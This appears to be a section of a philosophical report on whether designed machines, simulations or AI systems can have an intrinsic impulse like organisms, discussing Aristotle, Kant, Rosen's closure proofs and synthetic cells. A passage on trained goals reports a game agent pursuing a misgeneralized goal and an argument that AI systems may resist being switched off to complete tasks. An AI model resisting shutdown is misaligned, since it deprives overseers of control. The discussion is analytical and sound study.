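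If a programmer changes the set point of Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner from 10 to 3, it will pursue 3 just as well as it pursued 10, and nothing will go wrong. If a genetic engineer could give a mouse a target temperature of 50 °C, its proteins would start to unfold and it would die. The mouse's constitution, unlike the simulated learner's, restricts which set points it can have.

By this test the tortoises do better than many newer designs. The voltage at which a tortoise stopped depended on its motors and valves, so Grey Walter couldn't have changed it just by choosing a different number. Among Candia-Rivera's variables, temperature has a physical limit, because overheating can destroy a processor whatever threshold its program uses, but the limit on uncertainty is largely the programmer's decision.

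*Living systems* argues that the interaction between an organism and its environment doesn't justify the purposes that enactivists, including Froese and Di Paolo, ascribe to organisms. If that is right, bacteria lack goals of their own, just as machines do, and the set-point objection no longer distinguishes them.

### What is left when it fails

The other common objection is that a robot doesn't fall apart when it fails to reach its goal. If one of Grey Walter's robot tortoises had never found its hutch, it would have stopped moving, and he could have recharged it a year later.

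However, it is easy to make a robot fall apart when it runs out of energy. Wyder and colleagues program each Truss Link in a robot to let go of its neighbours when its battery gets too low. This hardly makes the robot more like an animal, because each link is still intact and could have been programmed to hold on.

Chemists have made synthetic cells that need a continuous process to exist and fall apart without it, though no one programmed them to. *DNA affects the phenotype of fuel-dependent coacervate droplets* describes droplets in which a fuel activates the building blocks while water constantly deactivates them. The droplets grow when there is plenty of fuel, and decay and dissolve when there isn't.

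SpudCell is almost the reverse. It makes many of its own proteins, but a lipid bubble can last for days without energy, so an unfed SpudCell would stop growing long before its membrane broke up.

| System | What its activity sustains | What remains if the activity stops |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | The positions of its magnets | The whole machine |
| Tortoise | Its battery's charge | The whole machine |
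| Truss robot | The number and arrangement of its links | Separate but intact links |
| Fuel-dependent droplet | The droplet | Dissolved building blocks |
| SpudCell | Its DNA, many of its proteins and its growth | A lipid bubble with its contents, for a time |

The droplets depend on their own activity to exist but make little of what they need, while SpudCell makes much more but depends less on its activity. A bacterium makes nearly all its own components and can't exist without the activity that makes them. Nobody has yet built a system with both features from separate molecules. Chemists can produce each feature separately, which suggests that neither is beyond engineering, though combining them may be harder than producing either one.

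### Metabolism in a simulation

A computer can already represent far more of a cell than chemists can build. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* describes a simulation by Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois, which follows the molecules of a bacterium through its 105-minute life cycle. The simulated cell grows, copies its chromosome and divides, but the graphics cards running the simulation don't make any membrane or DNA.

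For Boden, such a cell doesn't metabolise in the third sense. A program can assign its creatures packets of energy and make them budget these, but the packets are only numbers. The real energy that runs the program comes from a socket, and none of it goes into building or repairing a body.

The researchers Boden criticises include Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life, and Thomas Ray, who created the self-copying programs of Tierra. They answer that virtual creatures exist physically, in computers, and need energy, so they cease to exist if someone pulls the plug. Boden accepts this, but it shows only that virtual creatures metabolise in the weakest sense, which is also true of a spreadsheet. The claim that pulling the plug destroys them isn't quite true either, since a copy on a disk would survive.

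Langton and Ray also hold that the criteria of life are abstract. Reproduction and evolution, for example, concern how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Boden replies that metabolism is the exception, because it places life in the physical world. Langton and Ray could drop metabolism from the criteria, and since no definition of life is generally accepted, Boden couldn't easily prove them wrong. But this would only settle what to call the simulated cell, whose simulated repairs would still not maintain the graphics cards.

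A harder case for Boden is a program that repairs itself in memory where stray radiation occasionally flips a bit. Suppose the program keeps three copies of itself and regularly compares them, correcting any copy that disagrees with the other two. If it stopped while the radiation continued, errors would accumulate until no working copy was left. The program works to preserve a physical pattern, which a simulated cell does not do. It still fails Boden's third test, because it maintains the pattern but not the memory chips.

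Boden is less convincing about robots. Boden wrote in the 1998 paper that robots "as currently envisaged" don't metabolise in the third sense, and in the abstract of the published version (1999) ruled out living robots altogether unless they are biochemical. Boden's reason is that an organism can't create matter from nothing, so it has to synthesise the molecules of its own body, which takes many interlocking biochemical processes. This shows that a machine that rebuilt itself would need chemistry, but not that it would need the chemistry of proteins and lipids. A chip factory that refined its own silicon, made its own spare parts and replaced its own worn-out machines would be using chemistry throughout. Existing chip factories are nowhere near doing this, because they buy their machines and purified materials from other companies.

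## Does being designed rule out an intrinsic impulse?

Suppose engineers built a chip factory that refined its own silicon and replaced its own worn-out machines. They would have built it for a reason, presumably to get chips, and someone could object that the impulse to keep going was therefore theirs and not the factory's. No improvement to the factory would answer this objection, because the factory would still have been designed.

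In steps, the argument is:

1. People make an artifact for their own ends or for those of whoever will use it.
2. So an artifact's operation serves something outside the artifact.
3. If a thing's operation serves something outside it, its impulse to operate also comes from outside.
4. So no artifact has an intrinsic impulse.

The contrast between self-starting organisms and externally activated computers sounds like a summary of a tradition from Aristotle through Kant to Nicholson. All three contrast organisms with artifacts in roughly these terms, but none accepts that design alone makes the difference.

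### The bed and the watch

In book II of the *Physics*, Aristotle says that natural things, unlike artifacts, contain a source of their own change and rest. Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, quotes Aristotle's example of a couch, which as a couch has "no inborn impulse to change", although the stone or earth in it does. A wooden bed can burn or rot, but only because it is wood. Aristotle borrows another example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the result would be wood, not another bed.

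The source of change must also belong to a thing because of what that thing is, and not merely be located inside it. A doctor who cures himself has the cause of the cure inside him, but he has it as a doctor, not as a patient, and he only happens to be both. Papandreou remarks that if being located inside something were enough, the Trojan horse would be a natural being. By this standard, putting a timer inside a computer doesn't give the computer an impulse of its own.

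So far Aristotle seems to be on the argument's side. But Papandreou shows that he separates how a thing came to exist from what governs its behaviour once it exists. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the whole cosmos, including the animals. Aristotle could accept that story without calling animals artifacts, because animals would still have their own source of change. Origin and present behaviour can therefore combine in four ways:

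| | Has its own source of change | Lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| People helped to bring it about | Cultivated olive tree | Bed |
| Nobody did | Wild olive tree | Swallow's nest |

Aristotle had no example of a living thing made wholly by craft, and according to Papandreou he didn't think one was realistic. He did know of machines that could keep moving by themselves. Papandreou explains that these still count as artifacts because their ability to move comes from whoever built them. On its own, this reason would also make animals artifacts, since their ability to move comes from their parents.

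In section 65 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant contrasts organisms with a watch and concludes that an organism is not a "mere machine". One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch doesn't make other watches or replace its missing parts. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, compare the watch with Kant's example of a tree, which generates itself in three ways: it produces other trees, it grows, and its parts preserve one another.

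This contrast is about what watches and trees do. Kant's view of design was almost the reverse of the argument's conclusion. He thought we can't make sense of a purpose without supposing an intention behind it, so we have to study organisms as if someone had designed them, without claiming to know that anyone did. He called it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass without appealing to design. Gambarotto and Nahas discuss the complaint that he had discovered a new kind of purpose and then lapsed into the old one. Whether or not that complaint is fair, someone who has to imagine a designer to think of a tree as purposive can hardly claim that having a designer would deprive the tree of its own purposes.

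Nicholson comes closer to the argument that being designed rules out an intrinsic impulse. He says that we may infer from a machine, but not from an organism, that a creator made it according to a plan. But the argument depends on the reverse inference, that something with a maker is a machine. Nicholson rejects that inference when he grants that a living system engineered from scratch would act on its own behalf, by its own norms.

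### Cows, silk moths and insulin

The premise that people make artifacts for their own purposes is nearly true by definition, but one of those purposes can be to make something that has purposes of its own. An embryologist who injects a sperm into an egg acts for a purpose, yet nobody thinks the resulting baby's hunger belongs to the embryologist.

The step from the maker's ends to what the artifact serves is weaker, because something made to serve its maker's ends may also serve others. Farmers have bred dairy cows that give far more milk than a calf could drink, and engineers have modified *Escherichia coli* to produce human insulin. Nicholson says in a footnote that people who breed or modify an organism give it functions it wouldn't otherwise have, and so hijack some of its activity for themselves. The cow still digests, heals and fights infection for her own benefit. Often a single act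 serves both her and the farmer, as when she eats grass that nourishes her muscles and also goes into the milk.

Some breeding takes abilities away instead of adding functions. The domestic silk moth can't fly and depends on people to survive. Many farmed turkeys have such heavy breasts that they can't mate, so farmers inseminate them artificially. In 2015 two American laboratories announced strains of *E. coli* that they had altered to need an artificial amino acid not found in the wild. People now decide whether these organisms survive or reproduce. But the silkworm still builds its body out of mulberry leaves, and the bacterium still makes its own proteins once someone supplies the amino acid. An organism can therefore depend on people for something it needs to survive and still carry out the processes that keep it alive.

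Nicholson's footnote covers only organisms that had purposes before anyone interfered, since a function is extra only if it adds to what was already there. For an organism designed from the beginning, he relies on his view that a part's function depends on what it currently contributes to maintaining the system, regardless of why someone put it there.

The remaining step, inferring the source of a thing's impulse from what it serves, fails even inside the body. Nicholson says that organs, like machines, serve something beyond themselves, in their case the whole animal. Yet the heart's pacemaker cells serve the animal while firing without an outside trigger and rebuilding their own molecules.

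Nicholson quotes Paul Cossa's remark, from a 1957 book on cybernetics, that Ashby's homeostat tries one combination after another only because Ashby wanted it to. Ashby's intention explains why the homeostat exists and has its switches. But while it is running, a switch moves because a magnet has swung too far, whether or not Ashby is in the room. Cossa's remark therefore makes the step from being designed to lacking an intrinsic impulse look more plausible than it is. The homeostat has no purpose of its own because settling its magnets does nothing to keep it in existence, which would be just as true if it had come together by accident.

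### A man made by lightning

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such an accident in 1987. He is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact replica of him, made of different molecules. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and begins writing philosophy. Davidson denied that it could recognise the friends or mean anything by its words, because it had never met them or learned to speak.

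Davidson used Swampman to discuss thought and language, but philosophers of biology have asked whether Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood. On aetiological accounts, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in earlier generations. Swampman had no earlier generations, so his heart does not have this function. Basl defends this approach in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, though he thinks that creating things that are both artifacts and organisms forces us to re-examine the distinction between the two.

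Nicholson rejects aetiological accounts as too narrow for sciences such as physiology, which aren't mainly concerned with history. Tugby (2020), in *Organic Powers*, also thinks it is hasty to say that only evolved things can be organisms. He suggests that an organism might form through a chance meeting of particles, and that people might one day design one.

Even if the historical accounts are right about functions, they don't support the claim that being designed rules out an intrinsic impulse. They exclude Swampman, whom nobody designed, because he has no history of selection. If a designed organism's descendants competed for long enough, they would acquire the kind of history these accounts require.

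Swampman seems to have an intrinsic impulse as this report uses the term. From his first moment he has to breathe to stay alive, his heart beats without a trigger, and his cells pump ions and replace proteins. His organisation produces all this activity and depends on it.

A critic could reply that Swampman proves too little because he has no history, whereas a designed thing has one, and the wrong history might rule out an intrinsic impulse even if having no history doesn't. Some properties do depend on history in this way. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, isn't legal money. But a tendency to act doesn't, because two things that match molecule for molecule have the same tendencies, and in the same surroundings those tendencies do equally well at keeping them going. What people made a thing *for* does depend on its past. So one thing can have an extrinsic purpose because of its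 history and an intrinsic impulse because of how it is organised now.

Suppose chemists assembled a cell from purified molecules, none of them made by an organism, and it matched a natural *E. coli* exactly. (The synthetic cell of 2026 is far from this, since it used ribosomes from bacteria.) The cell would be an artifact, because the chemists designed it and wanted it for research. If design ruled out an intrinsic impulse, this cell would lack one, while a natural *E. coli* that does all the same things would have one.

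The contrast gets harder to defend when the cell divides. In good conditions, *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes. At that rate, after seven hours, or 21 doublings, the cell would have about two million descendants, each containing on average less than a millionth of the original material. These cells built themselves out of sugar and salts, without a chemist assembling them. Anyone who denies that the first cell had an intrinsic impulse must either deny it to all its descendants or say that it appeared at some division when nothing else about the cells changed. It is simpler to say that the first cell had an impulse as soon as its chemistry was running.

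The first cell would have two of the eleven features that Nicholson lists for machines, because a maker produced it and its parts existed before the whole, but its daughter cells would have neither.

### Two claims of necessity

Defining machines as things that don't maintain themselves wouldn't stop engineers from building something that does. The stronger claim, that nothing people design could come to maintain itself, needs an extra premise. Let M stand for "is a machine", S for "maintains itself", D for "is designed" and □ for "necessarily":

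- □(M → not S), the definition
- □(D → M), the extra premise
- □(D → not S), the conclusion

The inference is valid. But if "machine" already implies "doesn't maintain itself", then the extra premise says that nothing people design can maintain itself, which is the claim in dispute. Existing artifacts are evidence that designed things *usually* don't maintain themselves. Showing that they can't would require an argument about causes or organisation. The biologists Robert Rosen and Johannes Jaeger have made such arguments about computation, and the Aristotelian philosopher David Oderberg has made one about causation.

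### Can people manufacture living causation?

Oderberg thinks living things are distinctive because they exercise what he calls immanent causation. Tugby explains that this starts in an agent, ends in the same agent and happens for that agent's sake. Digesting a meal is an example. In transient causation, by contrast, one thing acts on another, as when a hammer hits a nail.

In a 2013 chapter, "Synthetic Life and the Bruteness of Immanent Causation", Oderberg argues that immanent causation is brute, meaning it doesn't reduce to anything simpler. On this view, nobody could make a living thing by assembling parts, because assembly provides only parts that act on one another. Chik (2025) takes the related position that living substances have a different causal history from inanimate things.

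If this argument is good, though, it applies equally to molecules in a pond, which also act on one another but which no one arranged. Oderberg would then have to say that chemistry alone did not produce the first organisms. This is consistent, but it makes his case depend on an extra cause at the origin of life, for which there is no independent evidence. It also makes design irrelevant, since an undesigned assembly of molecules would fail for the same reason as a designed one.

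Immanent causation also may not need to be brute. Tugby notes that Oderberg allows immanent processes to include transient ones, such as exchanges between the digestive organs. Closure of constraints could explain how transient processes together make up an immanent one, since each part of a cell acts on other parts but the cell as a whole maintains itself. Oderberg could answer that this doesn't account for acting *for the sake of* the agent.

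Tugby agrees that this part matters most. Without it, even a radioactive atom would qualify, because it decays with no outside trigger and the change takes place in the atom itself. To exclude the atom, Oderberg says that only organisms flourish by what they do. Tugby looks for a definition of flourishing that would draw a sharp line, finds problems with the options, and ends by considering that there may be no such line. If there is none, a system might have living causation only partly, and then it is hard to see why people couldn't build up to it.

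Oderberg has since proposed a practical test for life. His page of *Abstracts* describes a 2025 paper that defines living things operationally as those that can make mistakes, which he distinguishes from malfunctions. Another paper gives the example of young turtles that crawl the wrong way when they should head for the sea. The imaginary assembled *E. coli*, like its natural twin, would sometimes swim towards a chemical it couldn't eat. If the natural cell is making a mistake, so is the assembled one, because the test doesn't depend on who made the cell. Oderberg's remaining defence is to predict that nobody will ever assemble such a cell, a prediction that chemists could refute.

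### Has the word "machine" changed?

Nicholson objects to stretching the word "machine" to cover whatever organisms do, partly because the word has been used to argue for intelligent design. In 1998 the journal *Cell* published a special issue urging biologists to describe large groups of proteins as machines, and the phrase "molecular machine" caught on. Nicholson found that biologists use it mostly in reviews, titles and introductions, and seldom where they describe their research. But the intelligent design advocate Michael Behe takes the phrase literally, and argues that because machines have designers, cells full of machines must have had one.

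The roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin take the opposite view of the word "machine" in a 2021 paper, "Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines". They grant that organisms are unlike the machines critics describe, but think those descriptions are out of date. Machines now learn from experience, and evolutionary programs produce designs that no engineer planned. On their view, the concept of a machine has changed, so we can no longer infer what machines can't do from what clocks can't do.

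Bongard and Levin had already helped to make an awkward example, the xenobot, which they and their colleagues announced in 2020. Xenobots are clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre across. A program tried out many body shapes in simulation, and a biologist then shaped clumps of skin and heart muscle cells to match the best ones. The clumps could crawl, close cuts and live for a week or more on the yolk stored in their cells.

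A xenobot is designed, yet its parts maintain themselves, so design doesn't always exclude an intrinsic impulse. This doesn't show that people can create such an impulse, because the frog cells already had it before anyone put them together. The more ordinary changes that Bongard and Levin describe don't show this either, since a robot can learn to walk in a body that no person planned and still do nothing to replace its motors.

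They seem to be right that the meaning of "machine" has changed, and that Nicholson's vending machine is a poor guide to what engineers might build. But Nicholson is right that a word covering clocks, robots and frog cells explains little about any of them. Both sides could agree that people choose a xenobot's shape and that its cells do their own repairs, and still disagree about whether to call it a machine.

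### Goals that nobody wrote down

When programmers write a goal into a machine, it is easy to say whose goal it is. Trained AI systems are less clear. In training, a program measures how far a model's output is from what the trainers want, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. People choose L but don't choose the weights one by one or write down what the finished model will pursue.

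In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue that an AI system has not "grown" its goals the way an animal does. Training adjusts the system's weights to reduce an extrinsic loss but leaves its hardware unchanged, whereas an embryo builds its own body and boundary. They conclude that an AI's goal is imposed, while an organism's drive is inherent.

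This answer combines a point about origin with a point about present organisation. People's choice of the loss is a fact about origin, and if an outside origin made a goal extrinsic, animals' goals would be extrinsic too. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) recounts how the biologist Ernst Mayr attributed organisms' goal-directedness to a genetic program that natural selection, not the organism, had produced. Nahas rejects this account, arguing that purposes begin with agents and that a knife's purpose presupposes a user. That seems true of knives, but it doesn't show that one agent couldn't make another.

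The loss is also not part of the finished model, and a model can end up pursuing something else. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. This goal did not serve the people who trained the agent, and it did not help the agent to exist. A trained goal is therefore not always extrinsic or intrinsic in the senses used here.

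Bekkers and Ciaunica have a stronger argument about how today's systems are organised. The weights don't make or repair the hardware, and the hardware gains nothing from the model's success. That is a good reason to think these systems lack an intrinsic impulse, and it doesn't depend on Bekkers and Ciaunica's theory that consciousness is fundamental and a living body is how consciousness appears from outside. They say their standard doesn't depend on what a system is made of and that AI fails it "at present". But they also rule out any system whose control loop someone else designed. The imaginary *E. coli* would fail that condition even though it does everything a bacterium does, so the condition excludes too much.

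Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle to reach a similar view of AI. He treats AI systems as complex artifacts with layers of ends imposed by training, deployment and the institutions that use them, and these ends can conflict. He says they are extrinsic in the same way as a bed's function, because they don't arise from silicon and algorithms, just as "sleeping surface" doesn't arise from wood.

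An oak's ends arise from how the oak is organised, not from the nature of carbon and water, so the comparison with wood doesn't settle the matter. We would need to ask whether the AI system's ends also arise from how it is organised. Fourie mostly assumes that AI systems are artifacts and infers that they lack a source of change. On Papandreou's reading, Aristotle would require him to show first that they lack one.

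Fourie is more persuasive about why an AI system might try to preserve itself. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be so *if* some end is to be achieved. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks. Likewise, a system must keep running if it is to complete a long task, so it may resist being turned off even though nobody asked it to.

Such resistance would arise from the system's own weights and help it continue existing, so it could fit the wording of the definition of an intrinsic impulse. The fact that the system was trained would not rule this out. But the resistance would depend on the task in a way that an organism's self-maintenance does not. Fourie suggests that developers could weaken the tendency by making systems plan less far ahead. This wouldn't work on a bacterium, because it maintains itself without planning.

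## Is there a proof that no computer can be organised like an organism?

Something about computation might rule out an intrinsic impulse even if design alone doesn't. In *Life Itself* (1991), the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen claimed to prove that organisms are organised in a way that no computer program can fully capture. One admirer has called him biology's Newton, but several mathematicians and computer scientists think the proof is wrong.

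### Three maps

Rosen treated metabolism as a map, in the mathematician's sense of a rule that gives an output for each input. The map f takes materials, a, and turns them into products, b:

f(a) = b

As Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, explain, f stands for all of a cell's enzymes working together. Enzymes wear out, so Rosen added a second map, Φ, which uses the products of metabolism to make the enzymes again:

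Φ(b) = f

He called this repair, although Letelier and colleagues prefer "replacement", because the cell makes a new enzyme and doesn't mend the old one. But whatever does the replacing also wears out. A third map, β, must therefore regenerate Φ:

β(f) = Φ

A fourth map would then have to regenerate β, and so on for ever. Rosen avoided this regress by having b, which metabolism already produces, serve as β. Each map is then the output of another. He called this closure to efficient causation, using Aristotle's terms. In f(a) = b, the material cause of b is a and the efficient cause is f, and a closed system makes all its own efficient causes. The idea is a precursor of closure of constraints.

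It isn't obvious how a product could also be a map, and Rosen never gave a concrete example. Arithmetic on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, provides a small one. On this clock 8 is the same as 3, and 12 is the same as 2.

- Metabolism multiplies its input by 2. From an input of 4 it makes 8, which is 3.
- Replacement multiplies that product by 4 and uses the answer as the multiplier for a new metabolism. Since 3 × 4 is 12, which is 2, it makes "multiply by 2" again.
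- To regenerate the replacement map, the system divides metabolism's multiplier, 2, by the product, 3. The answer is 4, because 4 is the only number on the clock that gives 2 when multiplied by 3.

The product 3 therefore also works as the instruction "divide by 3", which recovers the replacement map from the metabolism.

This depends on allowing very few maps. If replacement could be any rule that assigns one of the five multipliers to each of the five products, there would be 5⁵, or 3,125, such rules. Of these, 625 would assign "multiply by 2" to 3, so the product wouldn't determine which rule was right. Letelier and colleagues conclude more generally that Rosen's loop can close only if the range of possible metabolisms is drastically smaller than he assumed.

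*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes a chemical version of the idea. A catalyst called STU joins two raw materials, S and T, to make ST. A second catalyst, SU, joins ST to a third raw material, U, to make more STU. STU also joins S and U to make SU. The system can make both of its catalysts because STU catalyses two different reactions.

### Rosen's argument

Rosen defined a mechanism, roughly, as a system for which a computer can simulate every model. Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, show that this amounts to a system that a finite list of states describes completely. They reconstruct his proof that a closed system can't be a mechanism. The proof uses a version of the loop in which f, like STU, does two jobs, making both b and Φ.

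1. Suppose the closed system is a mechanism. It is then the sum of its parts.
2. In a mechanism, each job belongs to a separate part. So f consists of one part that makes b and another that makes Φ.
3. Something has to make each of those parts. That is two jobs, so Φ also consists of two parts.
4. The part of f that makes Φ now has two things to make, so it must split as well, and the splitting never ends.
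5. A mechanism has only finitely many parts, so the closed system isn't a mechanism.

Rosen concluded that an organism has no complete computable model, although a computer may simulate any one of its reactions perfectly well.

Rosen's proof is only about simulation. Its conclusion is easy to confuse with the separate claims that a simulated organism doesn't maintain itself, however accurate the simulation, and that no machine could be organised like an organism, even if it had a body and could build things. His former student Aloisius Louie insists that Rosen never said artificial life was impossible, only that life is not computable.

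### The step that fails

Landauer and Bellman (2002), in *Theoretical Biology*, declared Rosen's mathematics incorrect and some of his assertions false. Chu and Ho make a more specific objection, to the step in his argument that gives each job its own part.

They imagine a grid like the Game of Life's, with a pattern that works as a computer in one half and nothing in the other. One square in the first half helps carry out the computation. If the same pattern runs in the other half instead and the first half is blank, the square is still on the list of states, but it no longer does that job. So even in a machine, what a part does depends on the rest of the system. If Rosen's assumption is false of machines, he can't use it to show that organisms aren't machines.

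An ordinary laptop illustrates the same point, because its processor can use the same transistors to run a program and to run the compiler that produces programs. Nobody has to divide the processor into two parts first.

Louie replied in 2007 that their argument was "null and void", and Chu and Ho answered him in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). The two sides still disagree, but the assumption about separate parts looks indefensible as a general claim about machines. The small chemical system is also a problem for Rosen's defenders, because it makes all its own catalysts and *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) describes a computer simulation of a simple system of this kind. Either making all its own catalysts isn't enough to make a system closed in Rosen's sense, or some closed systems have computable models. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* (Gatherer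 and Galpin, 2013) also models Rosen's system, in a programming language for biochemical networks, and discusses how far the result counts as a true realisation of it.

Louie and others also argue that Rosen's loop is impredicative and that no algorithm can handle a loop of this sort. An impredicative definition picks out a thing by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) reject both claims in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*. They argue that Rosen's maps define one another in a circle, which is ordinary recursion rather than impredicativity. They also point out that some impredicative systems are computable, including one that underlies several programming languages. Two of Rosen's defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, later accepted that impredicative definitions can be computable.

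### Writing the loop as a program

Mossio and colleagues also tried to write Rosen's loop as a program. They used the λ-calculus, a notation in which anything can serve as a function, as the input to a function or as its output. It can express every computation that a Turing machine can perform. Writing fA for "f applied to A", the loop becomes:

fA = B
ΦB = f
Bf = Φ

Substituting the first and third lines into the second leaves a single condition on f:

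f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Let G be the operation that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). Then f must be a fixed point of G, meaning that G leaves it unchanged. The λ-calculus has an operator, Y, that gives a fixed point for any operation. So f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it.

This shows that the equations have a solution that a computer can run, but running it never produces anything. To work out what f does, the computer has to evaluate ((fA)f)(fA), which begins with f, so it starts again. Mossio and colleagues present this solution only as a proof that solutions exist, and they expect others to be more biologically meaningful.

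A defender of Rosen could object that his definition of simulation requires the program to halt. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that the proof might be correct on that definition, but reply that no useful theory of computation leaves out programs that run for ever. It would be strange to leave them out when modelling life, since an organism's processes normally continue until it dies.

The objection also has a simpler answer. Programmers have written rings of programs in which each program prints the next and stops, and the last prints the first. If a ring of three programs ignores its input, the programs satisfy all three equations, and each one halts.

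Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, points out that Rosen's argument also assumes that a model of a living system can leave out time and material. Philosophers who think life depends on its material and unfolds over time can hardly accept that assumption, although some of them cite Rosen. Once a model includes time, the circle becomes a sequence in which this hour's enzymes make the next hour's, and a computer can follow that sequence without paradox.

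None of these objections shows that a computer *can* simulate an organism completely. Mossio and colleagues suspect that life may be uncomputable for other reasons. For example, a cell's interior is turbulent, and in a chaotic system a simulation that runs in discrete steps can drift away from the process it models. They admit that nobody has proved that life is uncomputable. Whether organisms can be simulated is therefore still an open question, and Rosen's argument doesn't show that they can't.

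### All or nothing

Rosen's argument has recently returned in a debate about consciousness. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that consciousness depends on a metabolism-like physical organisation, not on computation. They say it has been mathematically proven that living organisation doesn't reduce to mechanism, and they credit Louie with completing Rosen's proofs. They also argue that gradually adding mechanical parts could never produce a fully closed network of maps, because closure is all-or-nothing.

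Even if closure is all-or-nothing, it could still be reached gradually. An electrical circuit is either closed or open, yet someone can close it by adding wire a centimetre at a time. No current flows until the last centimetre is added, though that centimetre is no different from the others. The early cells that relied on metals in the surrounding rock may have reached closure in much the same way, when they replaced the last outside catalyst with one of their own.

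Bishop and Nasuto also compare descriptions of an organism's mechanisms to flat maps of a curved surface, each accurate only for a small area. This is a good warning against generalising from one reaction to a whole cell. But a complete atlas of the Earth, with a record of how its pages overlap, is enough to work out that the Earth is round. If the comparison holds, a full account of the parts and how they connect might reveal the closure too.

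They allow that a non-biological system might have the right physical organisation for consciousness, so even this revival of Rosen's ideas doesn't rule out a conscious artificial system with a body.

### Does a simulated organism maintain itself?

Rosen distinguished a simulation of a system from a model in a stricter sense, one whose own causes are arranged like the system's. In a Turing machine, the only efficient cause is the reading head, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. When a computer simulates an enzyme, the enzyme becomes data on the tape and the head carries out the operations. Mossio and colleagues accept this. Their three programs could write one another for ever, but none could make the head, and the researchers grant that life is not computable in this stricter sense.

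The glider in the Game of Life, which Beer found to be autopoietic by Maturana and Varela's definition, is a good test of whether this matters. Its "on" squares and the processes linking them produce one another. After eight steps it occupies none of the five squares it started in, so it has something like the turnover of matter that impressed Jonas. The glider maintains itself if "itself" means the pattern.

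But the glider does none of the physical work. A simple program for the Game of Life recalculates every square at every step, even the empty ones, so if a collision destroys the glider, the processor does as much work as before. But when a bacterium dies, the reactions that its enzymes were driving slow down or stop, because the bacterium was channelling the energy.

A simulation can contain patterns that reproduce their own organisation, but those patterns don't maintain the physical system they depend on. Boden reached the same conclusion about simulated metabolism. Someone could reply that the processor is the glider's physics, and that no organism maintains the laws of physics either. This seems fair as long as we are discussing what happens in the grid, but a processor, unlike a law of nature, wears out, and nothing the glider does can delay that.

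Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, present what they call the first formally provable autopoietic primitive. This software system has a fixed set of "perspectives", which score randomly chosen topics with differing competence. After each round, the system compares each perspective's average score with the group's and adjusts a table of corrections. All the perspectives receive the same signals, so the signals cancel out in this comparison, and the corrections depend only on the fixed competences and on which topics came up.

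Connor and Defant prove that the table settles into a unique statistical steady state, but this doesn't show that it produces itself. The system keeps updating its corrections, but nothing in it produces the perspectives or their competences. It therefore doesn't seem to be autopoietic by the definition Connor and Defant quote from Maturana and Varela, in which a network of processes regenerates those processes.

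### Algorithms that work for someone else

The biologist Johannes Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, citing the λ-calculus solution as an example, but denies that this makes them agents. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that an organism's basic goal is to go on existing, and that nobody gave it this goal. An algorithm, he argues, can act only on someone's behalf, because it gets everything from outside. People write its instructions, format its data, provide the computer it runs on and choose its target. He thinks this is true even of a language model that has learned from unlabelled text, because people still set it the task of completing phrases.

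Much of this is about where goals come from, which, as with design, doesn't determine whom they serve. Jaeger makes a stronger argument when he compares how cells and computers are organised. A cell's genes specify enzymes, some of which read and copy the genes, so the code produces the machinery that reads it. Proteins also fold into their working shapes only in chemical conditions that the cell as a whole maintains.

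Engineers keep software and hardware apart so that one computer can run many programs, so people can store, erase and reload an algorithm without harming it. Jaeger says that an algorithm cannot spend energy to persist. That is slightly too strong, because some programs repair themselves, but they don't rebuild the memory chips, and his argument depends on this difference.

He also concludes that algorithms won't achieve general intelligence, partly because he defines it to include setting one's own goals. A system could be very good at solving problems and still do nothing to keep itself in existence.

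*Naturalizing relevance realization* reaches a similar conclusion about agency using the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's fabrication-assembly systems, or (F,A)-systems, a successor to Rosen's maps. One cause in these systems is the cell's interior environment, which belongs to the whole cell and not to any one part. The resulting loops are described as collectively impredicative, so the objection that impredicative systems can be computable applies here too.

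### Machines that build

Jaeger's comparison suggests that a machine organised like an organism would have to generate its own hardware, which he thinks would take much more adaptable materials than engineers now have. He doubts that anyone will manage this soon, if ever, but that is a judgement about technology and not a proof.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began designing a machine that could reproduce. Its central part, a universal constructor, would build any machine from a description, given enough supplies. Given a description of the whole machine, the constructor would build a copy of it. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rosen objected that von Neumann had confused a universal computer with a universal constructor. A machine that can compute a description of something can't necessarily build it.

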